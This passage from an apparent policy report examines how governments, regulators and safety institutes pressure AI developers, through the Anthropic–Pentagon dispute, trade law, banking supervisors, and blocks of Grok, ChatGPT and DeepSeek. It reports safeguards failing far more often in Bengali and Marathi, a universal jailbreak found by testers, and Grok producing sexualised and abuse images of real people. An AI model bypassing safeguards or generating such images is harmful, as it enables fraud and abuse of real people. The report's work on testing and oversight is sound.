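The United States Department of Defense is a far larger customer than any Dutch ministry, but in 2026 it failed to get Anthropic to change its terms. In July 2025 the department had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

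The department argued that elected leaders and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation. It added that it had no intention of using Claude for illegal surveillance. Anthropic replied that current models are too unreliable to control weapons by themselves, and that the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do with personal information the government can legally buy. Anthropic was willing to support almost everything else the department wanted.

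On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a "supply chain risk". Calixto points out in *AI governance rules are being written without you* that Washington typically reserves that label for foreign adversaries that threaten critical military infrastructure. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said that its contract and technical controls ruled out the same kinds of surveillance and weapons.

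In March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, published draft contract terms along similar lines. Suppliers would have to license their AI for any lawful government purpose, and their systems could not refuse a request because of the company's discretionary policies. Suppliers would also have to tell the federal government, their largest public customer, whether they had modified a system to comply with non-federal rules, for example by adding a safeguard for Singapore or the EU.

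Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the president's order and the department's designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly about the dispute. The department had made a second designation under a different law, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it while the court considered the case. Anthropic could therefore work with civilian agencies but remained shut out of defence contracts. Both rulings were interim and left open whether the designations were lawful.

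The contract gave the department little leverage. Even the full $200 million over two years would have been less than 1 percent of Anthropic's sales, which were running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026. The label was a much bigger threat, because it could drive away companies that do business with the department. Anthropic's executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

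A developer that cared only about profit would probably have given in, especially with a rival ready to take the work. Anthropic had other reasons to refuse, since it had built its reputation on safety and many of its employees had joined because of that. Refusing also brought in some customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the order. Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast despite the loss of the department's business.

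The department still got frontier models from other companies. A very large buyer can usually find a supplier that will accept its terms, but it can't count on persuading one that thinks the request is wrong. This limit should matter less to deployer states than it did to the Pentagon, because they mostly want evidence and safeguards, and a developer like Anthropic has fewer objections of principle to those. The limit would still apply if they asked a developer to publish its training data or hold back a model.

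If the American government writes its draft terms into final contracts, developers will have one large customer that wants fewer restrictions and many small ones that want more. A developer can give each customer different filters, but a safeguard trained into the model would affect all of them, so the developer may leave it out even though the small customers want it.

Calixto argues that countries importing American AI inherit rules that the Pentagon and its suppliers have negotiated without them. This is too strong, because a ministry in Chile signs its own contract and can ask for its own terms. Calixto is more convincing on the need to check compliance after the contract is signed. The American military reportedly used Claude in operations in Iran and Venezuela, apparently beyond the limits Anthropic had tried to set, although neither side has confirmed the details. If a developer can't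 tell how customers use its model, those customers will have at least as much trouble finding out how it was trained. Calixto therefore wants public buyers to treat the right to audit as non-negotiable.

### What trade law allows

International trade rules make evidence conditions easier to defend than preferences for domestic suppliers. The main treaty, the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, binds only the WTO members that choose to join it. It has 22 parties, covering 49 WTO members because the EU counts as one party. The parties include the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore, but not India, the United Arab Emirates or China.

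Under the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, a party must treat suppliers from other parties no worse than its own, but only in purchases above certain values by the bodies it has listed. It may not demand *offsets*, such as local content or local investment, in return for a contract, although developing countries can negotiate exceptions when they join. It must also describe what it wants in terms of performance where it can, and must not use technical requirements to create unnecessary obstacles to trade.

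Singapore can therefore ask every bidder for the results of the same security test, provided the test is relevant to the purchase. If it accepted results only from a Singaporean laboratory, an American developer could complain that an equally good American test should count. Japan could find it hard to defend a large contract reserved for Japanese models, unless an exception applied. The agreement's exceptions include national security and measures necessary to protect human life or health, but a government can't easily invoke these for a program that summarises meeting notes.

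India and the UAE have more freedom under this agreement, which India uses for its local-content rules and Dubai for its seal. Separate trade agreements may still restrict them, and a powerful trading partner may retaliate even against a rule that no treaty forbids.

Some digital trade agreements also protect source code, the instructions that programmers write. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific agreement that includes Japan and Singapore, bars governments from demanding access to the source code of mass-market software as a condition of letting a foreign company sell it. A law that made every AI developer hand over its code could breach this rule. It is less clear whether the rule protects a model's trained parameters, which nobody writes by hand.

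The digital trade chapter of the CPTPP doesn't apply to government purchasing, and it lets companies agree to provide source code in commercial contracts. A ministry can therefore ask a supplier for source code access that its government might not be allowed to demand from the whole industry. Most conditions that require evidence don't need that exemption, because suppliers can provide test results, version numbers and notice of updates without revealing code.

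## Sector regulators acting on institute findings

An AI safety institute can find a fault in a foreign model, but it usually can't order anyone to deal with it. A deployer state can have the institute report the fault to its banking regulator, which can give orders to every bank in the country but seldom employs people who can test a frontier model. The regulator then tells banks to restrict their use of the model, and the developer has to repair the fault or lose some of the banks' business.

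### A safeguard that fails in Marathi

India's government announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies. The institute might want to know whether a frontier model's safeguards work in Marathi, the first language of more than 80 million people, because safeguards can be weaker outside English. In 2023 researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 1 percent of harmful requests in English and 13 percent of the same requests translated into Bengali.

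The institute can start with an ordinary paid account, because it wants to test the version that banks and the public use. It should still ask for permission, since a developer's terms may forbid attempts to break its safeguards. It also needs the developer's help to test a model before release or without its filters. Britain's AI Security Institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit. Schwab and colleagues report that independent evaluators complain of inconsistent access and of having days rather than weeks to work.

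The Indian testers write 500 requests for help in deceiving bank customers, such as a text message that impersonates a bank and asks for a one-time password. Marathi speakers translate the requests and judge whether the answers are useful, because a model that misunderstands a request may neither refuse it nor help. The model gives usable help with 10 of the English requests (2 percent) and 150 of the Marathi ones (30 percent). In a test of this size, chance could not plausibly explain that gap.

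The institute must then send the result to the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises the country's banks. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied require anyone to share the result with a named authority. A confidentiality agreement with the developer could also prevent the institute from sharing its result. The institute and the Reserve Bank could avoid both problems by agreeing in advance what the institute will share and how quickly the Reserve Bank will respond.

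The Reserve Bank needs a banking-related reason to act, and it has one if a fraudster can get a bank's own Marathi assistant to write convincing messages in the bank's name. It could then tell banks to switch off the Marathi service until they can show that the assistant refuses to write such messages.

A bank can satisfy that order and keep using the developer's model. It can translate each request into English and check the translation, add its own filter, or limit the assistant to questions about accounts. The fraudster can still write the same message with the developer's public chatbot. And if the bank leaves Marathi switched off, customers who speak little English or Hindi lose a service because of a fault they didn't cause.

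The developer's response depends on how much business the order puts at risk. Suppose Indian banks pay it $5 million a year for Marathi services. At the 42 percent margin used earlier, losing this business for three years would cost it $6.3 million in profit. Hiring Marathi speakers to write training examples, retraining the safeguard and testing it might cost $2 million. The developer would make the fix if it saw at least a one-in-three chance of losing the business otherwise.

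The developer might hesitate if it expected requests for ten more Indian languages at $1 million each, because the total cost of $12 million would exceed its profit from the Marathi contracts. But each new request would also put some of the banks' business in that language at risk, so the developer could lose more than the Marathi contracts.

A repair would probably reach all Marathi speakers, including users of the public chatbot, because the developer would gain little by keeping a weaker safeguard for some of them. Few foreign institutes have the staff to test in Marathi, so India could obtain a change that regulators in larger markets are unlikely to request.

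### Repairs made without a regulator

An institute can also report faults directly to the developer. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described changes they had made after tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. The testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness. OpenAI used more than a dozen reports of weaknesses from the British institute to strengthen its protections against biological misuse.

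Neither company was responding to a regulator's order. But both had invited the testers in and published their own accounts of the results, so the cases are evidence only about willing developers. A developer that disliked a finding could have kept quiet about it.

Singapore's institute has led a joint test that resembles the Marathi example. Members of the international network of institutes tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu, another Indian language with more than 80 million speakers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. So did the reliability of automated grading, which is a good reason to pay for human judges. The participants mainly wanted to improve their testing methods. Even if a developer repairs an open-weight model, users who have downloaded the old version can keep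 running it.

### Who can act on a finding

Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, but only the EU's can act on its findings. The institutes of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Switzerland, Australia, India, Singapore, Japan and South Korea have no enforcement powers.

Other public bodies do have such powers. The researchers counted 144 bodies with some part in governing AI, and 48 percent of them can enforce rules. Governments created only 31 of them specifically for AI. Four of those 31 have enforcement powers, and one of the four, a Kenyan commissioner's office, exists only in a bill.

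Because an institute has no enforcement powers, a developer can show it an unfinished model without giving evidence to a body that could issue fines. If a small country let its institute order changes, developers might stop cooperating, since they would lose little by testing elsewhere.

Developers may be just as reluctant if they expect everything the institute learns to reach the banking regulator. The institute could promise them a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to repair a fault before it tells the regulator. Security researchers commonly give software companies a similar deadline before publishing a flaw. The period would need to be shorter if criminals were already exploiting the fault.

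A deployer state could also send its evidence to the EU's AI Office. Iradukunda, whose proposal Schwab and colleagues summarise, suggests that countries keep databases of serious AI incidents, use the harm categories in the EU's Code of Practice, and share the data with the Office, which could then use its own powers. But the Office would probably give a failure in Marathi less attention than one in German, and Iradukunda warns that the better-resourced partner in such arrangements tends to choose the agenda and the methods.

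### Why banks follow guidance

A financial supervisor can make banks act without waiting for a new law by issuing *enforceable soft law*, which is guidance that creates no statutory duty but comes from a body with enforcement powers over those it addresses. A bank that ignores this guidance can expect to have to explain why at its next meeting with the supervisor. Schwab and colleagues found 55 provisions of this kind, 15 of them in four financial documents from the UAE, South Korea, Britain and Israel.

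The figure of 55 may be too high because it includes every recommendation from a body with enforcement powers. Only 32 recommendations have an enforcement route under a separate classification in the same study.

The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) issued a guidance note on AI dated 11 February 2026 and announced it on 23 February as a way to protect consumers and ensure responsible use of AI (CBUAE, 2026). The note is not legally binding, but Hadef & Partners' *AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE* (2026) advises banks to expect the central bank to use it in supervision. An expert who reviewed the Emirati findings for Schwab and colleagues considered the note hard law in practice, because a licensed institution that ignores it risks its licence.

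The central bank expects firms to secure audit and information rights from outside AI suppliers and to be able to suspend or end the use of their systems. This would help the central bank act on an institute's finding, because a bank can quickly obey an order to stop using a model only if its contract and software allow it. The central bank also expects firms to test for bias at least once a year and after any major change to a model. Both expectations give banks reasons to ask developers for documents and notice of changes.

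The central bank focuses mainly on how firms treat customers. It expects the most careful oversight of what it calls high-impact decisions, such as approving a loan or settling an insurance claim. Firms must also explain in Arabic and English how they use AI, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* (2026). This requirement gives banks some reason to check how well their models handle Arabic, but they could meet it without testing whether the safeguards work in that language.

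A developer that only sells banks access to a model is unlikely to need a licence from the UAE central bank, so the central bank has to reach it through the banks. Gibson Dunn's *UAE Central Bank Issues New Central Bank Law Consolidating Financial Sector Regulation* (2025) warned that a company could need a licence if its technology supported financial services, even indirectly, but the central bank has since offered a narrower interpretation. Mondaq's *Function Over Form* says that suppliers of software or infrastructure do not automatically need a licence, and Pinsent Masons' *CBUAE updates guidance for technology firms after regulation shift* (2026) reports confirmation that the relevant article creates no new categories of financial activity.

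**South Korea.** The Financial Services Commission published its AI guidelines on 22 January 2026, the day the country's AI Framework Act took effect. Under the guidelines, financial companies should immediately report any actual or possible AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk. They report it through the system they already use for other financial incidents. The guidelines are voluntary, and the commission set no penalty for failing to report.

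Still, a Korean bank could report a danger before any customer loses money. If the Korean institute showed that an attacker could manipulate a model that ten banks use to approve payments, the banks could treat the finding as a warning that a systemic incident may occur. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer reports a near miss only if it judges that the event has seriously weakened the model's safety case. Schwab and colleagues consider the Korean wording more demanding here but weaker on every other point.

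**Britain.** The FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury on 15 May 2026. The authorities judged that frontier models are already better than a skilled practitioner at carrying out cyberattacks, and work faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They told firms to fix weaknesses in their systems faster, limit access to their networks and manage the risks in outside software, including open-source code, but said they did not intend to create new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) interprets the statement as signalling how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules.

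The British authorities responded to a dangerous capability without waiting for a bank to suffer an attack. But they asked only financial firms to act. They also suggested that firms consider AI-enabled defences, so a bank following this advice could end up buying more from the companies whose models worry the regulators.

CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency agency, has added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours. The authorities learn from these reports about attacks on Indian networks, including banks' networks, but the rule doesn't require the developer of the attacker's model to do anything.

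When Schwab and colleagues made their count, India's proposals for AI in finance had less force than the Emirati, Korean or British documents. In August 2025 the FREE-AI committee, appointed by the Reserve Bank, recommended a system for reporting AI incidents in which the supervisor would be lenient with firms that reported early and in good faith. Banks had no duty to follow the recommendations because their supervisor had not adopted them, and the researchers classed none as enforceable.

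### The Emirates' new federal authority

On 14 June 2026 the UAE announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which reports directly to the cabinet. It combines the government's AI office, the digital-government part of the telecoms regulator, and a national data office that had never become fully operational. Schwab and colleagues count it as one of the four bodies created for AI with enforcement powers.

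That classification may be premature. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) describes the authority's mandate to propose laws, set standards and make federal bodies comply with them. It is less clear how far the authority can enforce rules against private companies. The UAE passed a data protection law in 2021, but by June 2026 it had not issued the regulations needed to apply it or clearly named a supervisor for the private sector. Morgan Lewis reports that businesses expect the new authority to issue the regulations and supervise the private sector, though its work on AI and digital government could delay both.

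For now, an institute with evidence of a fault in a model would probably get a faster response from the central bank than from the new authority, because the central bank already supervises the banks that use the model. The authority could be more useful for faults that affect ministries or several industries at once.

The 2023 data protection regulations of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial laws, contain the only two binding provisions that Schwab and colleagues recorded in the UAE. In 2026 the centre's data protection commissioner added a framework for accrediting outside bodies that certify AI systems. These bodies could use an institute's test results when deciding whether to certify a product. But the framework covers systems that process personal data, so a model's knowledge of biological weapons would be outside its scope.

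### India's ban on new card customers

The Reserve Bank of India has already cut foreign technology companies off from new business. In April 2018 it gave payment companies six months to store all their data on Indian payments only in India, and it required them to submit a report from an approved auditor. In *RBI takes supervisory action on Card Networks* (2021), the bank announced that American Express and Diners Club had not complied and could not add domestic customers from 1 May 2021.

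Mastercard received the same penalty that July. FinTech Futures' *Reserve Bank of India blocks Mastercard from onboarding new domestic customers* reports that the card companies had lobbied against the restrictions with the US government's support. Mastercard was disappointed by the decision but promised to provide any further details the regulator needed, according to BloombergQuint's *RBI Bars Mastercard From Taking On New Customers In India*.

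Existing Mastercard holders could keep using their cards, which limited the harm to the public. Part of the burden fell on banks. JURIST's *India bank regulator blocks Mastercard from issuing new cards* (2021) predicted that they would need new agreements with rival networks and possibly substantial changes to their operations. RBL Bank, which had issued its credit cards on Mastercard's network, turned to Visa. ThePrint noted that Visa and India's own RuPay were effectively the only networks left for new cards.

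The Reserve Bank lifted the restrictions on Diners Club in November 2021, Mastercard in June 2022 and American Express in August 2022, after each had satisfied it on data storage. Mastercard lost about eleven months of new business, and American Express almost sixteen.

The Reserve Bank had more direct power over the card networks than it has over AI developers. A 2007 law on payment systems required the networks to have its authorisation to operate, and the Reserve Bank used that law to restrict them. OpenAI and Anthropic need no such authorisation to sell a model to an Indian bank, so the Reserve Bank would have to give the order to the banks.

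The storage rule was also easier to check than a safeguard would be. An auditor can inspect servers to see where a company stores its data, but reasonable testers can disagree about whether a refusal rate is high enough. The networks could also comply by changing how they handled Indian payments, without changing anything for cardholders in Brazil. The case is good evidence that India can get large foreign companies to change how they serve the Indian market, but weaker evidence that it could get one of them to redesign a product sold worldwide.

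The Reserve Bank could still copy the form of the penalty by banning only new contracts. Suppose Indian banks pay a developer $200 million a year and are about to sign contracts worth another $100 million a year. At a 42 percent margin, losing both for three years would cost the developer $378 million in profit. But if the developer thinks a complete ban is unlikely because banks depend on its model, and puts the chance at one in ten, its expected loss is about $38 million. A ban on new contracts would cost it $126 million, but if it puts the chance of that ban at one in two, its expected loss is $63 million.

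The milder threat therefore gives the Reserve Bank more influence. But it leaves the faulty safeguard in every product that banks already use, so it suits faults that can be repaired slowly better than emergencies. It also works only if banks can choose a better supplier, which they can't do if every frontier model fails in Marathi. Even then, the first developer to make the repair could win the new contracts.

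### What sets off a duty

Financial supervisors wrote most of their reporting rules for problems they already knew about. When a bank uses AI, whether it must report a problem still depends on what happens to its customers, data or services.

| Event | Report that a financial firm would usually have to make |
|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI-written messages to empty accounts | Fraud or a suspicious transaction |
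| The bank's assistant reveals customers' records | A data breach |
| A change to the model stops payments | A service outage |
| An institute finds that the safeguard fails in Marathi, but nobody has exploited it | Probably none |
| An institute finds that the model helps users make a biological weapon | Probably none |

Schwab and colleagues conclude that an AI incident with no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction may trigger no duty to report, however serious its consequences. A supervisor can still act on its own initiative, as the British authorities did, but it then depends on the institute for evidence because banks don't have to report the incident.

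Supervisors can adapt existing reporting rules. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority already required financial firms to report suspicious activity, and in September 2025 it told them to include suspicions arising from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. The Reserve Bank could similarly tell banks to report within a week if an institute notifies them of a serious fault in a model they use. It would then know which banks were exposed and could compare their plans for dealing with the fault.

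A sector regulator would see only its own industry. The same fault might affect hospitals, insurers and telephone companies, each of which reports to a different regulator. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument that creates a body to combine reports across models and developers. A safety institute could do this without enforcement powers if regulators agreed to send it their reports.

Rules for particular industries rarely concern the developer's own model. Schwab and colleagues found 97 provisions in such rules, but only four call for an evaluation of the model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. Three are in Singapore's guidelines on AI in healthcare, and the fourth is in a British competition report.

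A supervisor's legal mandate is harder to extend than its reporting rules. The Reserve Bank could defend an order against a model that helps criminals impersonate banks, but it would struggle to defend one against a model that helps users make a biological weapon if every bank had restricted the model to answering questions about fees. The banks could argue that their use of the model was safe, and they would be right on the evidence a banking supervisor normally considers.

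## What happened when states restricted or threatened to restrict access

A government can cut off all of a developer's local business by having internet providers block its service, whereas a banking supervisor can threaten only its contracts with banks. Governments have blocked services, or threatened to, many times since 2010. Companies usually complied within weeks when the government wanted a filter, a privacy notice or a local legal representative. They tended to refuse or withdraw when they would have lost more by complying than by refusing. None of these cases clearly shows a deployer state getting a developer to retrain a frontier model or delay its worldwide release.

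### Grok in January 2026

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, an American AI company founded by Elon Musk that also owned the social network X. Late in 2025, X users found that they could use Grok to undress real people in photographs. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), users made and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images this way. The paper also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

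India made the first formal demand. On 2 January, its IT ministry sent X a notice demanding a report within 72 hours, according to ThePrint. The ministry also asked for an audit of how Grok processes prompts and generates images (Sinha, 2026, *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*). X could lose its safe harbour, which protects a platform from liability for what its users post. The company took two extra days to send a long reply, which the government complained lacked a plan for technical safeguards.

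X then blocked about 3,500 posts, deleted more than 600 accounts and promised stronger safeguards, according to government sources cited in *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (Sam, 2026). The concessions officials described did not include the audit, the part of the demand that would have given India the most information about the model.

Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on 10 January. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines on 16 January. All three restored it after xAI or X made promises:

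- **The Philippines** lifted its ban after five days. xAI had pledged to modify Grok for the Philippine market and leave out the image-manipulation features behind the deepfakes, according to NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X’s AI Chatbot Grok* (2026). Officials said they had checked the safeguards, though Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that they based their conclusion on information from xAI.
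- **Malaysia** restored access after twelve days. Its regulator had met X's representatives and received what it called "initial assurances", according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026).
- **Indonesia** kept its block for three weeks, as The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports. X sent the minister a letter promising technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal policies and a procedure for handling incidents. The ministry said it would verify these measures and could block Grok again, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

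These three countries have about 435 million people, or 5 percent of the world's population, and probably account for a smaller share of Grok's revenue. They could act without an investigation or court case, and the company responded to each of them within weeks.

The company only partly kept its promises. Two days after Indonesia restored access, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported that nine reporters had tested the chatbot and obtained sexualised images even after telling it that the subjects did not consent. Grok's public account on X, where the problem was most visible, was producing fewer such images than before, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

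### Which pressure changed Grok

X's largest concession applied worldwide. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the change covered every user, including paying subscribers. X also promised to *geoblock* the generation of such images, switching it off for users in countries where the images are illegal, and said xAI was doing the same in the separate Grok app.

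Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok only days earlier, but other governments were acting at the same time. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) gives most of the dates below. Ofcom is Britain's online safety regulator.

| January 2026 | Governments | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India sends its notice, and Paris prosecutors confirm an investigation | |
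| 5 | Ofcom demands an explanation | |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | |
| 9 | | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California's governor calls for an investigation, and its attorney general promises action | X announces the worldwide limit and geoblocking |
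| 16 | The Philippines blocks Grok | |

The first limit came before any country had blocked Grok. The Philippine ban came two days after the worldwide change, so it can't explain that change, although The Star lists the Philippines among the countries whose backlash preceded it. Indonesia and Malaysia could have contributed, but the dates are just as consistent with influence from Britain, the EU and California.

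The British threat probably put more of the company's money at risk than the Asian blocks did. Ofcom warned that X could face a ban or a multimillion-pound fine, which threatened the social network and its advertising, whereas the Asian governments had blocked only the chatbot. Geoblocking would have met Indonesia's demand, so that demand gave the company little reason to change Grok elsewhere. Once several rich countries wanted the same limit, a single rule for everyone was simpler and less embarrassing to defend.

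The Asian blocks may still have made the British threat more believable by showing that governments would cut off Grok. Nobody outside the company can measure that effect. The stronger evidence of the three states' influence is limited to a letter to Indonesia, a meeting in Malaysia and a local pledge to the Philippines. The worldwide limit reached users in Indonesia on the same day as users in countries that had done nothing.

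Countries that did not block Grok had other ways to maintain pressure, but these were slow. Japan said it would consider every option to prevent inappropriate images, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). In Britain, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X* (2026), Ofcom found on 3 February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction. The online safety law covers services where users share content with one another, and Grok is not such a service.

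Ofcom could still take action against X. In October it disclosed new restrictions on Grok and said it had begun deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December, when a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones.

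American politics may have slowed some governments. Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) reports that on 13 January a State Department official warned Britain that "nothing is off the table" if Ofcom acted against X. Sinha noticed that India's IT ministry, which had once sent police to deliver notices to a technology company, used a more measured tone this time. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines restricted access to Grok anyway. It probably helped that few of their businesses relied on Grok and that other companies' chatbots were still available.

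### Orders over personal data

Italy had restricted ChatGPT almost three years earlier. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing a data leak, the lack of an age check and the lack of a clear legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data. OpenAI cut off Italian users itself. The regulator then published a list of conditions, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

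OpenAI's concessions varied in geographic reach. It asked Italian users to confirm their age, gave people across Europe a form for objecting to the use of their personal data in training, and expanded its privacy notice. Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, it gave users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of future training. OpenAI did not attribute that setting to Italy's order, so the order may only have hastened it.

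Italy has 59 million people, but the market at stake was larger because the same data protection law applies throughout the EU. Regulators in several other countries had begun asking questions about ChatGPT, and in April the European authorities set up a joint task force on it. An order from a state outside such a bloc would have put less pressure on the developer.

Italy's later fine achieved less than its restriction. The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds in March 2026, according to *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* (Sun, 2026). By then, OpenAI had long since made the changes it had offered to get ChatGPT back online.

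The Chinese developer DeepSeek responded differently to two regulators in early 2025. It told Italy that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it. Italy ordered a block, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. In South Korea, DeepSeek stopped new downloads in February after the privacy regulator raised concerns, while existing users kept their access. Downloads resumed in late April, about ten weeks later, with a revised Korean privacy policy and an option for users to keep their prompts out of training. DeepSeek had also stopped sending those prompts to another Chinese company. Neither restriction applied to DeepSeek's open-weight models.

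Brazil came closest to interfering with training. Sun records that Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's use of personal data for training in July 2024. Meta responded by switching off its generative AI features in the country. The authority lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify Brazilians and make it easier for them to object. Brazil thus affected whose posts Meta could use, but Meta could still decide which abilities its models would have and when to release them.

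### India's advisory on untested models

India briefly tried to control AI releases. On 1 March 2024, its IT ministry advised platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory followed a dispute over an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

Indian founders and foreign investors objected that start-ups would have to wait for officials' permission before launching products. Within days, a minister said the advisory was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models.

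No developer had to decide whether to leave the Indian market. The ministry had made a broad demand without defining an unreliable model or specifying the tests a model had to pass, and its legal authority to enforce the demand was doubtful. The advisory also put Indian companies that used foreign models at risk, which gave the government a domestic reason to back down.

### BlackBerry and X

In 2010 several governments threatened to block BlackBerry, the smartphone whose encrypted messages their security services could not read. Its Canadian maker, Research In Motion (RIM), had about 46 million subscribers worldwide.

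In 2010, the United Arab Emirates had about 500,000 BlackBerry users, or 1 percent of the worldwide total. On 1 August, its telecoms regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry messaging, email and web browsing from 11 October. Three days before the deadline, the regulator said the services now complied with Emirati rules and could continue. Neither the regulator nor BlackBerry's maker, Research In Motion, disclosed what the company had agreed to. Saudi Arabia, with about 700,000 users, interrupted the messaging service for a few hours in August and then let it continue, citing progress in talks.

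India had around a million BlackBerry users, or 2 percent of the total. It gave RIM, BlackBerry's maker, until the end of August 2010 to provide access to encrypted messages and email, then extended the deadline twice. RIM gave the authorities a way to intercept Messenger chats but refused to open the encrypted email of corporate customers, saying that those customers held the keys and it had no master copy. Changing the design would have damaged the product for companies everywhere. By 2013 India could intercept consumer messages and had given up its demand for corporate email.

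Brazil's dispute with X in 2024 was about speech. The Supreme Court ordered X to suspend accounts that it accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X refused, closed its Brazilian office and missed a deadline to name a new legal representative. On 30 August Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered internet providers to block X, which had roughly 20 million Brazilian users. He also froze money belonging to Starlink, the satellite internet company of X's owner, Elon Musk, and threatened daily fines for people who reached X through a virtual private network.

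X complied within six weeks. It blocked the accounts in Brazil, appointed a representative and paid about $5 million in fines, and the court restored access on 8 October. Musk had resisted the orders as censorship, so his objection to complying was partly one of principle. But the block showed that the court would carry out its threat, and millions of Brazilians joined Bluesky, a competing network, while X was unavailable.

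### Companies that withdrew or held back

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required large platforms that carried news to bargain with publishers over payment. Meta could avoid this requirement with little loss by removing news, which it began doing on Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users on 1 August 2023. It kept news off even during severe wildfires that month, despite public anger and an appeal from the prime minister.

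Google had also threatened to remove news but agreed that November to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year. People search for news and expect to find it, whereas Meta said that news made up less than 3 percent of what users saw in their Facebook feeds. Meta could also keep its 40 million potential Canadian users and the advertising shown to them, so the profit at stake (V in the earlier calculation) was only what news added to the service.

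Australia had a slightly better result with a similar law in 2021. Facebook removed news for about a week, then restored it after the government amended the bill. Facebook later paid publishers, but said in 2024 that it would not renew the deals.

The EU has about 450 million people and much more spending power than India, yet companies have withheld AI products there too. In May 2023, Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries but left out the EU, where Ireland's data protection regulator had not received a detailed briefing. The regulator used the delay to get Google to give users more information and more control over their data, and Bard launched in the EU in July.

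In 2024 Meta withheld from European companies a version of its open-weight Llama model that could process images, and blamed regulatory uncertainty. It did the same with the next generation in 2025. Europeans also waited about eighteen months longer than Americans for Meta's AI assistant, which launched there with fewer features. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones by about five months, citing the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Both companies could avoid a demand without leaving Europe, because they could keep selling their other products there.

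OpenEvidence, an American company that makes a medical AI tool, withdrew from both the EU and Britain, citing regulatory risk. Two partners at the law firm DLA Piper gave this example in an op-ed published by the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation. They also cited a survey of over 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60 percent of EU and British developers reported delayed launches and a third had removed features to comply. Sixty percent reported delayed access to frontier models.

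The op-ed argues against heavy regulation, and a survey cannot establish how many of the products would have launched on time without such regulation. Companies also have a reason to blame delays on rules they want weakened. Still, the examples make it doubtful that a smaller country could always stop a developer from holding products back.

A regulator may also want a service to withdraw. Sun reports that three services for making nude images of people left Australia in June 2026 under pressure from its online safety regulator. The government did not want Australians to have these services, so the companies could not use the threat of leaving as leverage.

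### Comparing the cases

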